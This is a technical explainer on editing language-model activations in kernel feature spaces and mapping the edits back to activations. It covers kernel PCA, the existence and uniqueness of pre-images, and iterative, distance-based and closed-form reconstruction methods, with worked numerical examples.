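# Mapping Edits from Kernel Feature Spaces Back to Model Activations

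## What kernel feature spaces are and why edits must be mapped back

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next token. Researchers can change the model's behavior without retraining it by editing these vectors while it runs. Most methods add a fixed direction to the vector or remove one. A smaller group first maps the vector into another space, defined by a kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two vectors), and edits it there, because a pattern that is curved in the original space can be flat in the new one. The rest of the model still operates on vectors in the original space, so the edited point must be mapped back. Usually no original-space vector corresponds to it exactly, and finding one that corresponds closely is called the pre-image problem.

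### Activations, steering and erasure

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a vector of d numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position. The components of each layer then compute outputs from the stream and add them to it. Attention heads use the current position and all earlier ones, while multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. Everything the later layers do with that token depends on the activation, so changing it changes the output.

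Steering means changing activations at run time to bring out or suppress a behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, count it among the ways such research might make AI safer. One widely used recipe is the difference of means. Collect activations from prompts that show the behavior (set B) and from prompts that do not (set A), average each set, and subtract:

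v = μ_B − μ_A,  then replace x by x + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. Because v does not depend on x, every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, a limitation that Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) stress in *Kernelized Activation Steering*.

Concept erasure instead aims to change activations so that a classifier can no longer predict some property from them, such as a person's gender. The simplest version picks a unit vector w and subtracts the activation's component along it, giving x − (w·x)w, which is an orthogonal projection. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, it is therefore enough to project away v, the same difference of means that steering adds. The LEACE method itself uses a non-orthogonal projection, which gives the same guarantee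 while disturbing the activations as little as possible on average. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A classifier with a curved boundary may still tell apart two classes that have the same mean but differ in shape.

### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel k(x, y) takes two activations and returns a number that scores their similarity. Not every function qualifies. It has to be symmetric, and for any finite set of activations x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ and any real weights a₁, …, aₙ the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾) must never fall below zero. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, explain what the condition buys. Whenever it holds, there is a function φ, the feature map, that sends each activation to a point in some vector space where

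k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩,

the ordinary inner product of the two points. That space is the feature space, or in full a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

A small case shows what the features are. Let x and y have two coordinates each and take k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)². Multiplying out the square gives

x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + 1,

and each term is a product of something that depends on x alone and the same thing for y. So the feature map is

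φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, 1).

For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the kernel gives (5 + 1)² = 36, and the inner product of the two six-number feature vectors is 9 + 4 + 12 + 6 + 4 + 1, also 36. Evaluating the kernel doesn't require computing the features. This saves little work when there are six features, but for an activation of 4,096 numbers, the same kernel has about 8.4 million.

The points at distance r from the origin form a circle, which no straight line contains. The kernel straightens this curve in the sense that all its points satisfy one linear equation in the feature space, where their first two features add up to r². The direction (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) therefore measures the squared radius, which no direction in the original plane can do.

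The other kernel that matters here is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). Its value is 1 when x and y coincide and falls toward zero as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, because the matrix of kernel values among N distinct points has full rank however large N is, and a space with finitely many dimensions would cap the rank (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022, *Kernelized Concept Erasure*). Nobody can list infinitely many features, so every computation has to use kernel values. Since k(x, x) = 1, every image φ(x) has length one, and the squared distance between two images is 2 − 2k(x, y). The distance between two images is therefore always less than √2, however far apart the activations are.

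### The case for editing in a curved space

Researchers make edits in kernel feature spaces and map them back to activations because they suspect that models store some concepts on curves. Standard steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this hypothesis on concepts with a built-in order. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. When they moved an activation from one day to another in a straight line, the path cut through the loop and the model's probability jumped between non-adjacent days. When they moved it along the loop, the probability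 passed through the days in sequence.

They also found that, for months of the year, the distance between two activations along the curve correlated at 0.89 with the distance between the model's output distributions, while the straight-line distance correlated at 0.53. The corresponding correlations were 0.999 and 0.36 for age, but 0.99 and 0.89 for weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar curves for continuous quantities such as temperature, and finds that the output changes smoothly when an intervention follows them.

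This is good evidence that some concepts lie on curves. It is weaker evidence for kernels, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a spline through the averages and used no kernels. Weekdays and ages also have an order that a trait like honesty may lack.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, looked for curvature in behavioral concepts such as power-seeking. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an activation to a short code and rebuild it. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two codes under a learned metric by the straight-line distance between them. Many ratios were well away from 1, so they rejected linearity. This inference is weak because a decoder that only stretched its codes by a factor of two would give a ratio of 2 everywhere without any curvature. Their metric also lengthens distances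 wherever the autoencoders disagree.

Curvature may not matter much in practice. *LEACE* cites work describing features as linear subspaces and suggests that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. Abdullaev and colleagues, who propose a kernel method themselves, grant that the linear hypothesis has held up surprisingly well on many tasks. The difference of means can also fail for a reason other than curvature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes activations that overlap along the line between the two means, although another linear boundary separates them fairly well. In that case, the remedy is a better linear direction. However, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a kernel classifier could still recover gender from word representations after linear erasure, and Curveball steering beat linear steering on several concepts but lost on others.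 The hypothesis that curvature matters enough to justify kernel editing is still being tested, and whether it holds probably varies by concept.

### Kernel PCA

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a data set varies most. Kernel PCA does the same for the images φ(x), using only kernel values. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from m training activations x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾.

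1. Compute the kernel matrix K, an m × m table with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾).
2. Center it. PCA needs data with mean zero, and the mean image φ̄ may have infinitely many coordinates. But the matrix K̃ = HKH, where H = I − (1/m)**11**ᵀ and **1** is a column of m ones, holds the inner products of the centered images all the same.
3. Find the eigenvectors of K̃ and keep the q with the largest eigenvalues. Call them c₁, …, c_q, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_q, all above zero, and rescale each so that λⱼ‖cⱼ‖² = 1. The entries of cⱼ are the weights of one component in the feature space, ψⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ(φ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − φ̄), and the rescaling gives that component length one.
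4. Project a new activation x. Collect its kernel values with the training set in a column k_x, center that column as k̃_x = H(k_x − (1/m)K**1**), and compute zⱼ = cⱼᵀk̃_x for each j.

The q numbers z = (z₁, …, z_q) are the kernel coordinates of x. The first three steps run once, in advance, but step 4 must run on every activation the method edits, which takes m kernel evaluations each time. N'konzi and Klus illustrate the advantage of kernel PCA over ordinary PCA with two noisy nested circles, of radius 1 and 0.3. In the two leading coordinates of ordinary PCA, one circle is still inside the other, but in the two leading coordinates of kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel, a straight line separates them.

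The computation in steps 1 to 3 grows with the cube of m, so large training sets need an approximation. The Nyström approximation replaces the full feature map with a finite one, computed from the kernel values between an activation and a limited set of landmark points. Random Fourier features approximate a kernel that depends only on x − y, such as the Gaussian, with the inner product of two finite vectors, which hold the values of randomly drawn waves at x and at y.

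### From an edited point to an activation

In ordinary PCA the way back is a matrix product. Put the q directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and let x̄ be the mean of the data. Then

z = Wᵀ(x − x̄)  and  x̂ = x̄ + Wz.

Mapping z back with the second formula loses whatever part of x lies outside the q directions. It preserves any edit to z, because encoding the result again gives exactly the edited z.

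The same procedure in kernel PCA gives the point φ̄ + Σⱼ zⱼψⱼ in the feature space. To run the model, we need an activation y with φ(y) equal to this point, but kernel PCA gives no formula for y. Often no such y exists, because the images φ(x) lie on a curved surface of lower dimension than the feature space (in the example above, two dimensions rather than six), and an edit moves the point in a straight line off this surface. Even without an edit, the point can lie off the surface, because the projection discards everything outside the q components. The pre-image problem is to find an activation whose image is equal or as close as possible to a given point in the feature space.

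The activation (1, 0) has features (1, 0, 0, √2, 0, 1). If we raise the first feature from 1 to 4 to try to move the point out to radius 2, no activation has exactly the edited features, because x₁ would have to satisfy both x₁² = 4 and √2·x₁ = √2. The activation with the nearest features is roughly (1.88, 0). When an exact counterpart exists, and whether there can be more than one, depends on the kernel.

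Every intervention in a kernel feature space encodes an activation, edits the encoded point, and returns an activation to the model. Curveball steering encodes with kernel PCA and adds a multiple of the difference between two class means in kernel coordinates. Kernelized concept erasure encodes with Nyström features and projects out a direction. Raval and colleagues list an approximate inverse among the requirements for any nonlinear steering method and call it the most challenging one. E denotes the encoder, and D denotes the inverse map, meaning whatever function turns the edited point back into an activation. Two errors measure how well D works.

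The *round-trip error*, ‖x − D(E(x))‖, is the distance between an activation x and its reconstruction without an edit. It has the same units as the activations. Some methods save the residual, x − D(E(x)), and add it back after the edit.

The *feature-space error* is ‖φ(y) − t‖, where t is the edited target and y is the activation that D returned for it. If t is a weighted sum Σᵢ gᵢφ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) of training images, as it is in kernel PCA, then kernel values are enough to compute the error:

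‖φ(y) − t‖² = k(y, y) − 2 Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾) + Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢgⱼ k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾).

A small round-trip error does not imply a small feature-space error. In the six-feature example, suppose D divides the fourth and fifth features by √2 and returns the results. D recovers every unedited activation exactly, so its round-trip error is zero. But D doesn't use the first feature, so for the target above, where that feature is raised to 4, it returns the original activation, (1, 0), and the edit is lost. The feature-space error is 3, while the best available activation, near (1.88, 0), has an error of about 1.33.

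## Checking whether an edited point has a matching activation, and how many

A search for the activation that matches an edited point can go wrong in three ways. No activation may map exactly to the point, several may approximate it equally well, or a tiny change in the point may greatly change the best approximation. Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, connect these failures to Hadamard's definition of a well-posed problem, which requires that a solution exist, be unique, and depend continuously on the data. They attribute the failures to the feature space having more dimensions than the input space. If there is no exact match, one can only measure how close the best approximation comes. If several activations tie, one needs an extra rule to choose among them. If the best approximation is unstable, one needs a smoother inverse map, which will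 sometimes return something other than the best approximation.

### Why an edit usually leaves the surface

For activations of 4,096 numbers and the kernel (x·y + 1)², the images φ(x) form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions in a space of about 8.4 million dimensions. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a sum or a shift of images to lie on that surface.

*Input space versus feature space in kernel-based methods* (1999) shows how to compute distances along this surface from the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, a short step of length δ between activations becomes a step of about δ/σ along the surface, whatever its starting point or direction. The surface is therefore stretched evenly, although it bends.

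Because the surface of images bends, the average of two different images lies off it. Every Gaussian image has length one, and the average of two different vectors of length one is shorter than that. Honeine and Richard picture each image as a bell-shaped bump centered on its activation. A sum of bumps with different centers is never a single bump. The distance from the average to the surface depends on how far apart the two activations are relative to the bandwidth σ. If they are 0.1σ apart, the average lies only about 0.002 from the surface. If they are σ apart, it lies about 0.20 away. For small separations, this distance grows with the square of the separation, so edits that are short compared with σ stay very close to the surface.

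### A worked example in two dimensions

Let each activation have two numbers and take k(x, y) = (x·y)². This is the earlier quadratic kernel without its constant term. The features are the products of pairs of coordinates, and they fit in a 2 × 2 matrix:

φ(x) = xxᵀ, with rows (x₁², x₁x₂) and (x₁x₂, x₂²).

The inner product of two matrices xxᵀ and yyᵀ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which equals (x·y)². Every row of xxᵀ is a multiple of x, so the matrix has rank one, or zero if x is zero. The sum of two such matrices usually has rank two, and no activation maps to a matrix of rank two.

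The images of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a 1 in one corner of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their midpoint is half the identity matrix, with 0.5 in both diagonal positions. If y has length r, the squared distance from φ(y) to this midpoint is

r⁴ − r² + 1/2.

The distance to the edited point depends only on the length r of y. It reaches its minimum of 0.5 at r² = 1/2, so every vector of length about 0.707 is an equally good pre-image.

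If the two images are weighted 0.501 and 0.499 instead of equally, the best pre-image becomes (0.708, 0) or its negative. Swapping the weights changes it to (0, 0.708) or its negative. The swap moves the target by less than 0.003 but the pre-image by about 1. An imbalance a million times smaller would still determine the direction, so computing more precisely doesn't remove the instability. For this kernel, the best pre-image is the eigenvector of the target matrix with the largest eigenvalue, scaled by the square root of that eigenvalue (if it is positive). The direction becomes unstable when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, which is easy to check.

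The sign of an activation is also ambiguous, even without an edit. Reversing the sign of both coordinates leaves their products unchanged, so x and −x have the same image, although they are opposite inputs to the later layers of a language model.

With the constant term restored, k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)², the squared distance from φ(y) to the midpoint of the same two images is

r⁴ + r² − 2(y₁ + y₂) + 3/2.

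This function is strictly convex, and its only minimum is at (0.5, 0.5). The constant term makes the best pre-image unique, but its distance from the target is still 0.5. *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for the problem to be convex, and others for it to be non-convex, when the kernel depends on the distance between x and y or on their inner product.

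Convexity depends on the target as well as the kernel. With the constant term kept, a target that averages the images of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) has two nearest pre-images, at about (1.73, 0) and (−1.73, 0). Their images are both about 2.65 from the target, while the image of the midpoint, (0, 0), is 4 away. If one of the original images gets slightly more weight in the average, the pre-image on its side becomes the only nearest one.

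The Gaussian kernel behaves similarly. The midpoint of two images has a single nearest pre-image, halfway between the activations, as long as the activations are no more than 2σ apart. Beyond that distance there are two. At 4σ, each is almost exactly one of the original activations, and its image is 0.71 from the target. If an edit gradually shifts the weight from one of these images to the other, the nearest pre-image hardly moves until half the weight has shifted, and then it jumps to the other activation. Someone increasing the steering strength along this line would see almost no effect until that jump.

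### Conditions for an exact, unique pre-image

For some kernels a formula gives the exact pre-image whenever there is one. Muandet and colleagues cite a result from chapter 18 of Schölkopf and Smola's 2002 textbook: if an exact pre-image exists and the kernel is an invertible function of x·y, the pre-image is easy to compute. Honeine and Richard write out the computation. Suppose the target t = Σᵢ gᵢφ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) is the image of some y, and let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then

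Σᵢ gᵢ k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, eⱼ) = ⟨t, φ(eⱼ)⟩ = k(y, eⱼ).

The left side contains only known quantities. The right side is a function of y·eⱼ, which equals yⱼ, so inverting that function gives yⱼ. With the kernel (x·y)³, for example, yⱼ is the cube root of the left side. Doing this for every j recovers the whole activation. The method works for polynomial kernels (x·y + c)ᵖ of odd degree p, and a variant works for kernels that are invertible functions of distance, such as the Gaussian.

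The formula returns a vector even when no exact pre-image exists, and that vector's image can be far from the target. In the earlier example, the kernel is (x·y)³ and the target is the midpoint of the images of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking cube roots gives (0.79, 0.79), whose image is 1.22 from the target. The image of the zero vector is closer, at 0.71, and those of the best approximate pre-images, (0.79, 0) and (0, 0.79), are at 0.5.

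The formula can be used to test whether an exact pre-image exists. If one does, it must be the vector the formula returns, so we only need to compute that vector's feature-space error. If the error is zero up to rounding, that vector is the pre-image. Otherwise, no activation matches the target exactly.

For uniqueness, the feature map has to be injective, which means that no two activations share an image. N'konzi and Klus prove that it is injective if the feature space contains the coordinate functions. A point f in the feature space doubles as a function of the activation, whose value at x is ⟨φ(x), f⟩. The condition therefore asks for a point pᵢ, for each i, such that

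⟨φ(x), pᵢ⟩ = xᵢ for every activation x.

If φ(x) = φ(y), then taking the inner product of both sides with each pᵢ gives xᵢ = yᵢ, so x and y are the same activation. In the six-feature example, p₁ is (0, 0, 0, 1/√2, 0, 0), which extracts x₁ from the feature √2·x₁. The inner products of an edited target with the pᵢ give the coordinates of the only activation that could map to it exactly. The decoder that N'konzi and Klus propose relies on this.

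N'konzi and Klus write that the condition holds for polynomial kernels on any domain, and their definition of a polynomial kernel allows the constant to be zero. The worked example shows that this claim is too broad. Every feature of (x·y)² is a product of two coordinates, so x and −x have the same features and the feature map is not injective. Every function in the feature space therefore has the same value at x and −x, which rules out the function x₁. The proof of the theorem is sound, but a polynomial kernel of degree two or more meets the theorem's condition only if the constant is positive, which adds the coordinates to the features. Their wider class of kernels, power series in x·y with no negative coefficients, meets it only if the coefficient of the linear term is positive. Their experiments with a polynomial kernel used a constant of 1, so this doesn't affect them.

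The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The kernel (x·y)³ has no linear features, but the cube roots of its features xᵢ³ recover every coordinate. The Gaussian kernel, on the space of all activations, also fails the condition. Its images have length one, so every function in its feature space is bounded, but xᵢ is unbounded. Its feature map is still injective, because the squared distance between two images, 2 − 2k(x, y), is zero only when x = y. The cosine kernel, which N'konzi and Klus also tested, is not injective because it compares only directions, so x and 2x have the same image.

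Injectivity guarantees at most one pre-image for a point on the surface. Most edits end up off the surface, where injectivity does not guarantee a unique nearest pre-image. For example, the kernel (x·y + 1)² is injective, but the midpoint of the images of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) has two nearest pre-images.

When an edited point lies off the surface, even a nearest pre-image may not exist. *Non-linear reduced modeling of dynamical systems using kernel methods and low-rank approximation* (2017) argues that one exists for the Gaussian kernel and for (x·y + 1)ᵖ. With the polynomial kernel, φ(y) moves arbitrarily far from the target as y grows, so the search can stay within a bounded region, where a continuous function always has a minimum. The Gaussian argument takes the logarithm of Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾), so this sum has to be positive, but edits can make some weights gᵢ negative. For the target −φ(x),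 for example, the distance keeps shrinking as y moves away from x, so no activation is nearest. Kernel PCA avoids this problem because its weights always add up to 1. The mean image contributes 1 in total, and each centered component contributes 0. The integral of the sum over all activations is therefore positive, so the sum must be positive somewhere. This means a nearest pre-image exists for any Gaussian kernel PCA target, however strong the edit is.

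### Ambiguity from keeping only a few coordinates

Kernel PCA adds another source of ambiguity because it keeps only q coordinates. Suppose an activation has 2,048 numbers and q is 20. Finding an activation with given coordinates then means solving 20 equations in 2,048 unknowns. Near a solution where the equations are independent, the solutions form a 2,028-dimensional set. An injective feature map doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the encoder keeps only 20 projections of φ(x).

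For example, the kernel (x·y + 1)² has six features in two dimensions. If the only retained coordinate measures the squared radius, all points on a circle around the origin have the same value, even though all six features together distinguish them.

"Does this edit have a pre-image?" can therefore mean two things. Asking for φ(y) = t, a match in the whole feature space, usually gives no solutions. Asking for E(y) = z, a match in the retained coordinates, usually gives either an enormous number of solutions or none. The feature-space error combines the two. Since the q components are orthogonal,

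‖φ(y) − t‖² = ‖E(y) − z‖² + ‖R(y)‖²,

where R(y) is the part of φ(y) − φ̄ outside the retained components. Minimizing the error favors activations with a small R(y), even at some cost to the coordinates. An unedited activation may not even be the nearest pre-image of its own projection, because another activation can have nearly the same coordinates and a smaller R(y).

This is useful for removing noise, and Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues looked for approximate pre-images for that purpose, among other applications, in *Kernel PCA and De-noising in feature spaces*. People who remove noise this way hope that the discarded part is mostly noise. In steering, however, the discarded part can hold most of what the model has stored about the token, so the nearest pre-image can be the wrong one to use.

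An edit can also produce coordinates that no activation matches. With the Gaussian kernel, φ(x) is less than √2 from the image of every training point under φ, so it is also less than √2 from the mean of those images. The vector z of kernel coordinates therefore has length below √2 for every activation. If an edit lengthens z to √2 or more, no activation has those coordinates. Checking this before any search takes one line, but passing the check doesn't guarantee that a match exists.

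A nearest pre-image still exists beyond that limit, but it becomes less informative as α grows. The steering direction outweighs everything else in the target, so the nearest pre-image approaches a maximum of a function that depends on the steering direction but not on the activation being edited. If that maximum is unique, very strong steering sends every activation toward the same point.

### Rules for choosing one activation

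When many activations match an edited point, a method needs a further rule to pick one, whether or not its designers state it. In the example where the only coordinate is the squared radius, suppose we start from the activation (1, 0) and edit the coordinate from 1 to 4. Every point on the circle of radius 2 then matches the edit.

One rule is to choose the matching activation nearest the starting one. This gives (2, 0), which has the new radius and the original angle. Adding back the residual after the edit is also meant to preserve what the coordinates leave out.

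Another rule is to stay near the training data. *Multi-View Kernel PCA for Time Series Forecasting* (Pandey, De Moor and colleagues, 2023) describes a kernel smoother, which averages a few training points and gives more weight to those with higher kernel values. The result lies among those points, and with a single neighbor it is a training point. *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods* (Kwok and Tsang, 2004) instead uses distances in the feature space to locate the answer relative to the training points. In the circle example, such methods can return a point near radius 2, but its angle comes from the training points they used. The starting angle has no influence because the coordinate doesn't record it.

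A weighted sum of data points can lie far from the data. *Differential Spectral Damping Gap Adaptive Regularization for Ill-Conditioned Kernel Methods* (2026) uses the Nyström approximation to compute the pre-image as Σⱼ wⱼlⱼ, where the lⱼ are the landmarks. The weights are w = W⁻¹k_q, where W is the kernel matrix of the landmarks and k_q is the column of kernel values between the query and each landmark. When W is close to singular, some weights become extreme and push the pre-image far from the data.

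Two landmarks with a Gaussian kernel value of 1 − 10⁻⁶ are about 0.0014σ apart. If an edit raises one landmark's entry in k_q by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, their weights change by 1,000 in opposite directions, and the returned activation moves by 1.4σ. An edit can make the two entries differ this much, although no real activation could. Adding 0.001 to the diagonal of W as regularization reduces the change in the weights from 1,000 to about 1. Regularization controls instability that comes from inverting W, but it can't make the nearest pre-image continuous in cases like half the identity matrix, where the problem itself is discontinuous.

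Averaging is a third rule, and regression applies it implicitly. In *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf learn the inverse map from examples, avoiding difficult or unstable numerical optimization. If the regression minimizes squared error and is flexible enough, its best prediction for given coordinates is the mean of all the training activations that share them. This map can be smooth where the nearest pre-image jumps, but the mean of several good pre-images may be a poor pre-image. If the training activations lie evenly around each circle, the regression returns (0, 0) for every radius, and the edit has no effect on the output. Real activations are unlikely to be so symmetric, and when they aren't, the average retains some of the signal.

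Methods that search by optimization often have no explicit rule, and the starting point of the search decides among the candidates.

For steering, staying near the starting activation is usually best, since the discarded dimensions hold information that the edit should not change. In concept erasure, those dimensions may also hold traces of the concept, so keeping them can bring the concept back.

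## Finding the activation by optimization or distance matching

Several methods map each edited point back to an activation by solving a new problem for that point instead of training an inverse map. They keep the training activations x⁽ⁱ⁾ and the weights gᵢ of the target t = Σᵢ gᵢφ(x⁽ⁱ⁾). Some search for the activation whose image under φ is closest to t. Others compute what the activation's distances to known activations, or its inner products with them, should be, and then solve for its position.

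### Fixed-point iteration

Mika and colleagues start from the feature-space error. For the Gaussian kernel, k(y, y) is always 1, so the only part of the squared error that depends on y is −2S(y), where

S(y) = Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾).

Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing S. Its gradient is (1/σ²) Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾)(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − y). Setting this to zero and solving for the y outside the kernel gives

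y = Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾) x⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾).

Because y also appears inside the kernel values on the right, this equation doesn't yet give a solution. Mika and colleagues put a guess into the right side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. Each new guess is a weighted average of the training activations, in which those close to the current guess get the most weight. Each step requires m new kernel values, or about m × d multiplications for activations of d numbers.

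Each step moves y uphill on S by σ²/S(y) times the gradient, so there is no step size to choose. *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* identifies the procedure as a majorize-minimization algorithm. At each step, such an algorithm minimizes a simpler function that equals the error at the current guess and lies above it everywhere else, so the error cannot rise. With the Gaussian kernel, a quadratic function meets these conditions if no weight gᵢ is negative. Kernel PCA often produces negative weights, and then this argument does not apply.

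Mika and colleagues tested the iteration on 256-pixel scans of handwritten digits, using 3,000 for training. When each method used its best number of components, kernel PCA removed Gaussian noise with a squared error 1.6 times lower than ordinary PCA's. But on clean digits, ordinary PCA reconstructed the image better once they kept more than about ten components, while kernel PCA turned a particular "3" into a more typical one. The clean-digit result is more relevant to steering, which should preserve an activation's individual details.

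### Dependence on the starting point

Suppose activations are single numbers and the target is the mean of the images of 0 and 2. One step of the iteration then simplifies to

y ← 1 + tanh((y − 1)/σ²).

If σ is 1 or more, the iteration converges to 1 from every starting point. If σ is 0.5, an iteration that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.62, then 0.09, and settles near 0. One that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.38, then 1.91, and settles near 2. One that starts at exactly 1 never moves, even though the feature-space error is 1.11 there and only 0.71 near 0 or 2, so stopping doesn't guarantee that the iteration has found a good pre-image.

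An iteration that is taking very small steps may also still be far from the answer. At σ = 2, each step reduces the remaining distance by about three quarters. At σ = 1, an iteration that starts at 0.9 moves only 0.0003 in its first step and takes about 15,000 steps to get within 0.01 of the answer. A rule that stops the search when steps become small would end this one immediately.

Negative weights cause worse trouble. Suppose σ is 1 and someone steers an activation near 2 toward 0 but overshoots, so that the target is 1.5φ(0) − 0.5φ(2). The best pre-image is about −0.08, and the iteration reaches it from a start at 1. But from a start at 1.7, a natural choice if that was the original activation, the iteration jumps to 7.7 and then bounces between about 2 and 3.4, around the point where the error is largest. This happens because the denominator S(y) is negative at 1.7, which reverses the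 direction of the step. Mika and colleagues argue that the denominator is positive near the solution, and they recommend a new starting point when it gets small, but their argument concerns projections without an edit. After an edit, it is worth checking the sign of S at the original activation before the first step.

The iteration also breaks down when all the kernel values are close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a Gaussian kernel value rounds to zero once two activations are more than about 14σ apart. If the guess is that far from every training activation, the step is zero divided by zero. Multiplying all the kernel values by a common factor before rounding avoids the division by zero and leaves the average unchanged, but the result still isn't useful. If the nearest training activation is 30σ away and the next one 31σ, the nearest has more than 10¹³ times the kernel value, so the method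 returns nearly a copy of it. This is easy to detect because one normalized weight is close to 1.

Abrahamsen and Hansen's *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-Images for Kernel PCA De-Noising* reviews several suggested starting points for the search. A random start can be slow, because the error is almost flat far from the data. The original input works if the noise is low. Other options are the mean of a few neighbors and the output of the distance method described below. The simplest way to check whether the result depends on the starting point is to run the search from two or three of these and compare the feature-space errors.

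For the polynomial kernel (x·y + 1)ᵖ the corresponding step is

y ← Σᵢ gᵢ ((y·x⁽ⁱ⁾ + 1)/(y·y + 1))ᵖ⁻¹ x⁽ⁱ⁾.

Kwok and Tsang tried this with p = 3, and it never converged, even after repeated restarts. The simplest case, where the target is the image of a single activation x, suggests why. Here x is an exact pre-image, and near x each step multiplies the remaining error by −2r²/(r² + 1), where r is the length of x. If r is greater than 1, the error grows. With x = 2, a start at 1.9 goes to 2.17, 1.75 and 2.45, further from x each time. Digit images and language-model activations usually have lengths much greater than 1. Gradient descent with a small enough step avoids this instability, but it can still stop at a local minimum.

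### Locating the point from distances

Kwok and Tsang avoid the search altogether. Their method resembles satellite positioning, with training activations as the satellites.

1. Compute the squared distance D² from the target to the image of each training activation. This takes only kernel values.
2. Pick the n nearest. They used ten.
3. Convert each feature-space distance into the distance δ that the activations themselves would have. For the Gaussian kernel, D² = 2 − 2exp(−δ²/2σ²) between two images, so δ² = −2σ² log(1 − D²/2).
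4. Find the activation whose squared distances to the n neighbors fit these values. Each equation contains the unknown squared length of y, but subtracting the average of all the equations removes it. The rest is a linear least-squares problem.

Like the formula for exact pre-images, step 3 has to invert the kernel, so it works for the Gaussian kernel and for polynomial kernels of odd degree, and also for the sigmoid kernel tanh(v·(x·y) − c). With the polynomial and sigmoid kernels, one first recovers the inner products and then uses δ² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y. (The 2003 conference version prints the first two terms squared, which is a slip.)

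The method also assumes that the answer lies in the flat space through the n neighbors, which has at most n − 1 dimensions. With ten neighbors and activations of 4,096 numbers, the returned activation can vary in at most nine directions around the neighbors' mean. Any part of the original activation outside that space is lost unless the method adds it back.

Kwok and Tsang's method beat the fixed-point iteration on noisy digits in every comparison that used the Gaussian kernel. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 0.04 to 0.72 decibels higher, and the gain was larger with 300 training images per digit than with 60. They chose the number of components for each test image by looking at the clean original, which isn't available in practice.

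They write that the method doesn't suffer from numerical instability or local minima, and it doesn't depend on a starting point. However, it always returns a point, even when the distances contradict each other. In the example with 0 and 2 and σ = 0.5, step 3 looks for a point 0.38 away from both, although they are 2 apart. Least squares returns 1, the worst point between them. Measuring the distances from the returned point reveals the contradiction, because they are 1 instead of 0.38.

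Step 3 also fails if a strong edit pushes the target so far that D² reaches 2, because the logarithm is then undefined. The images of two activations are never that far apart, so clipping the value to get a number would only hide the problem.

### Matching inner products

In *A closed-form solution for the pre-image problem in kernel-based machines* (2011), Honeine and Richard introduced a conformal-map method that matches inner products instead of distances. "Conformal" means angle-preserving, and the angles between activations stay the same if all their inner products do.

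The method first looks for a set of directions in the feature space along which the training images have the same inner products as the training activations themselves. It then computes the target's coordinates along these directions, and solves for the activation whose inner products with the training activations match the target's. Let X be the d × m matrix with the training activations as columns, K the kernel matrix and g the column of the target's weights. The result is

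y = (XXᵀ)⁻¹X(XᵀX − ηK⁻¹)g,

where η ≥ 0 penalizes long directions. The formula holds for any kernel, and there is no iteration. It does assume that both inverses exist. XXᵀ has one only if the training activations span all d dimensions, so 4,096-number activations require at least 4,096 training examples or a substitute such as the pseudoinverse.

When η is zero, the formula reduces to y = Xg = Σᵢ gᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾, which combines the activations using the same weights that combine their images into the target. In the example with 0 and 2, this gives 1 for every bandwidth, even those for which 1 is a bad answer.

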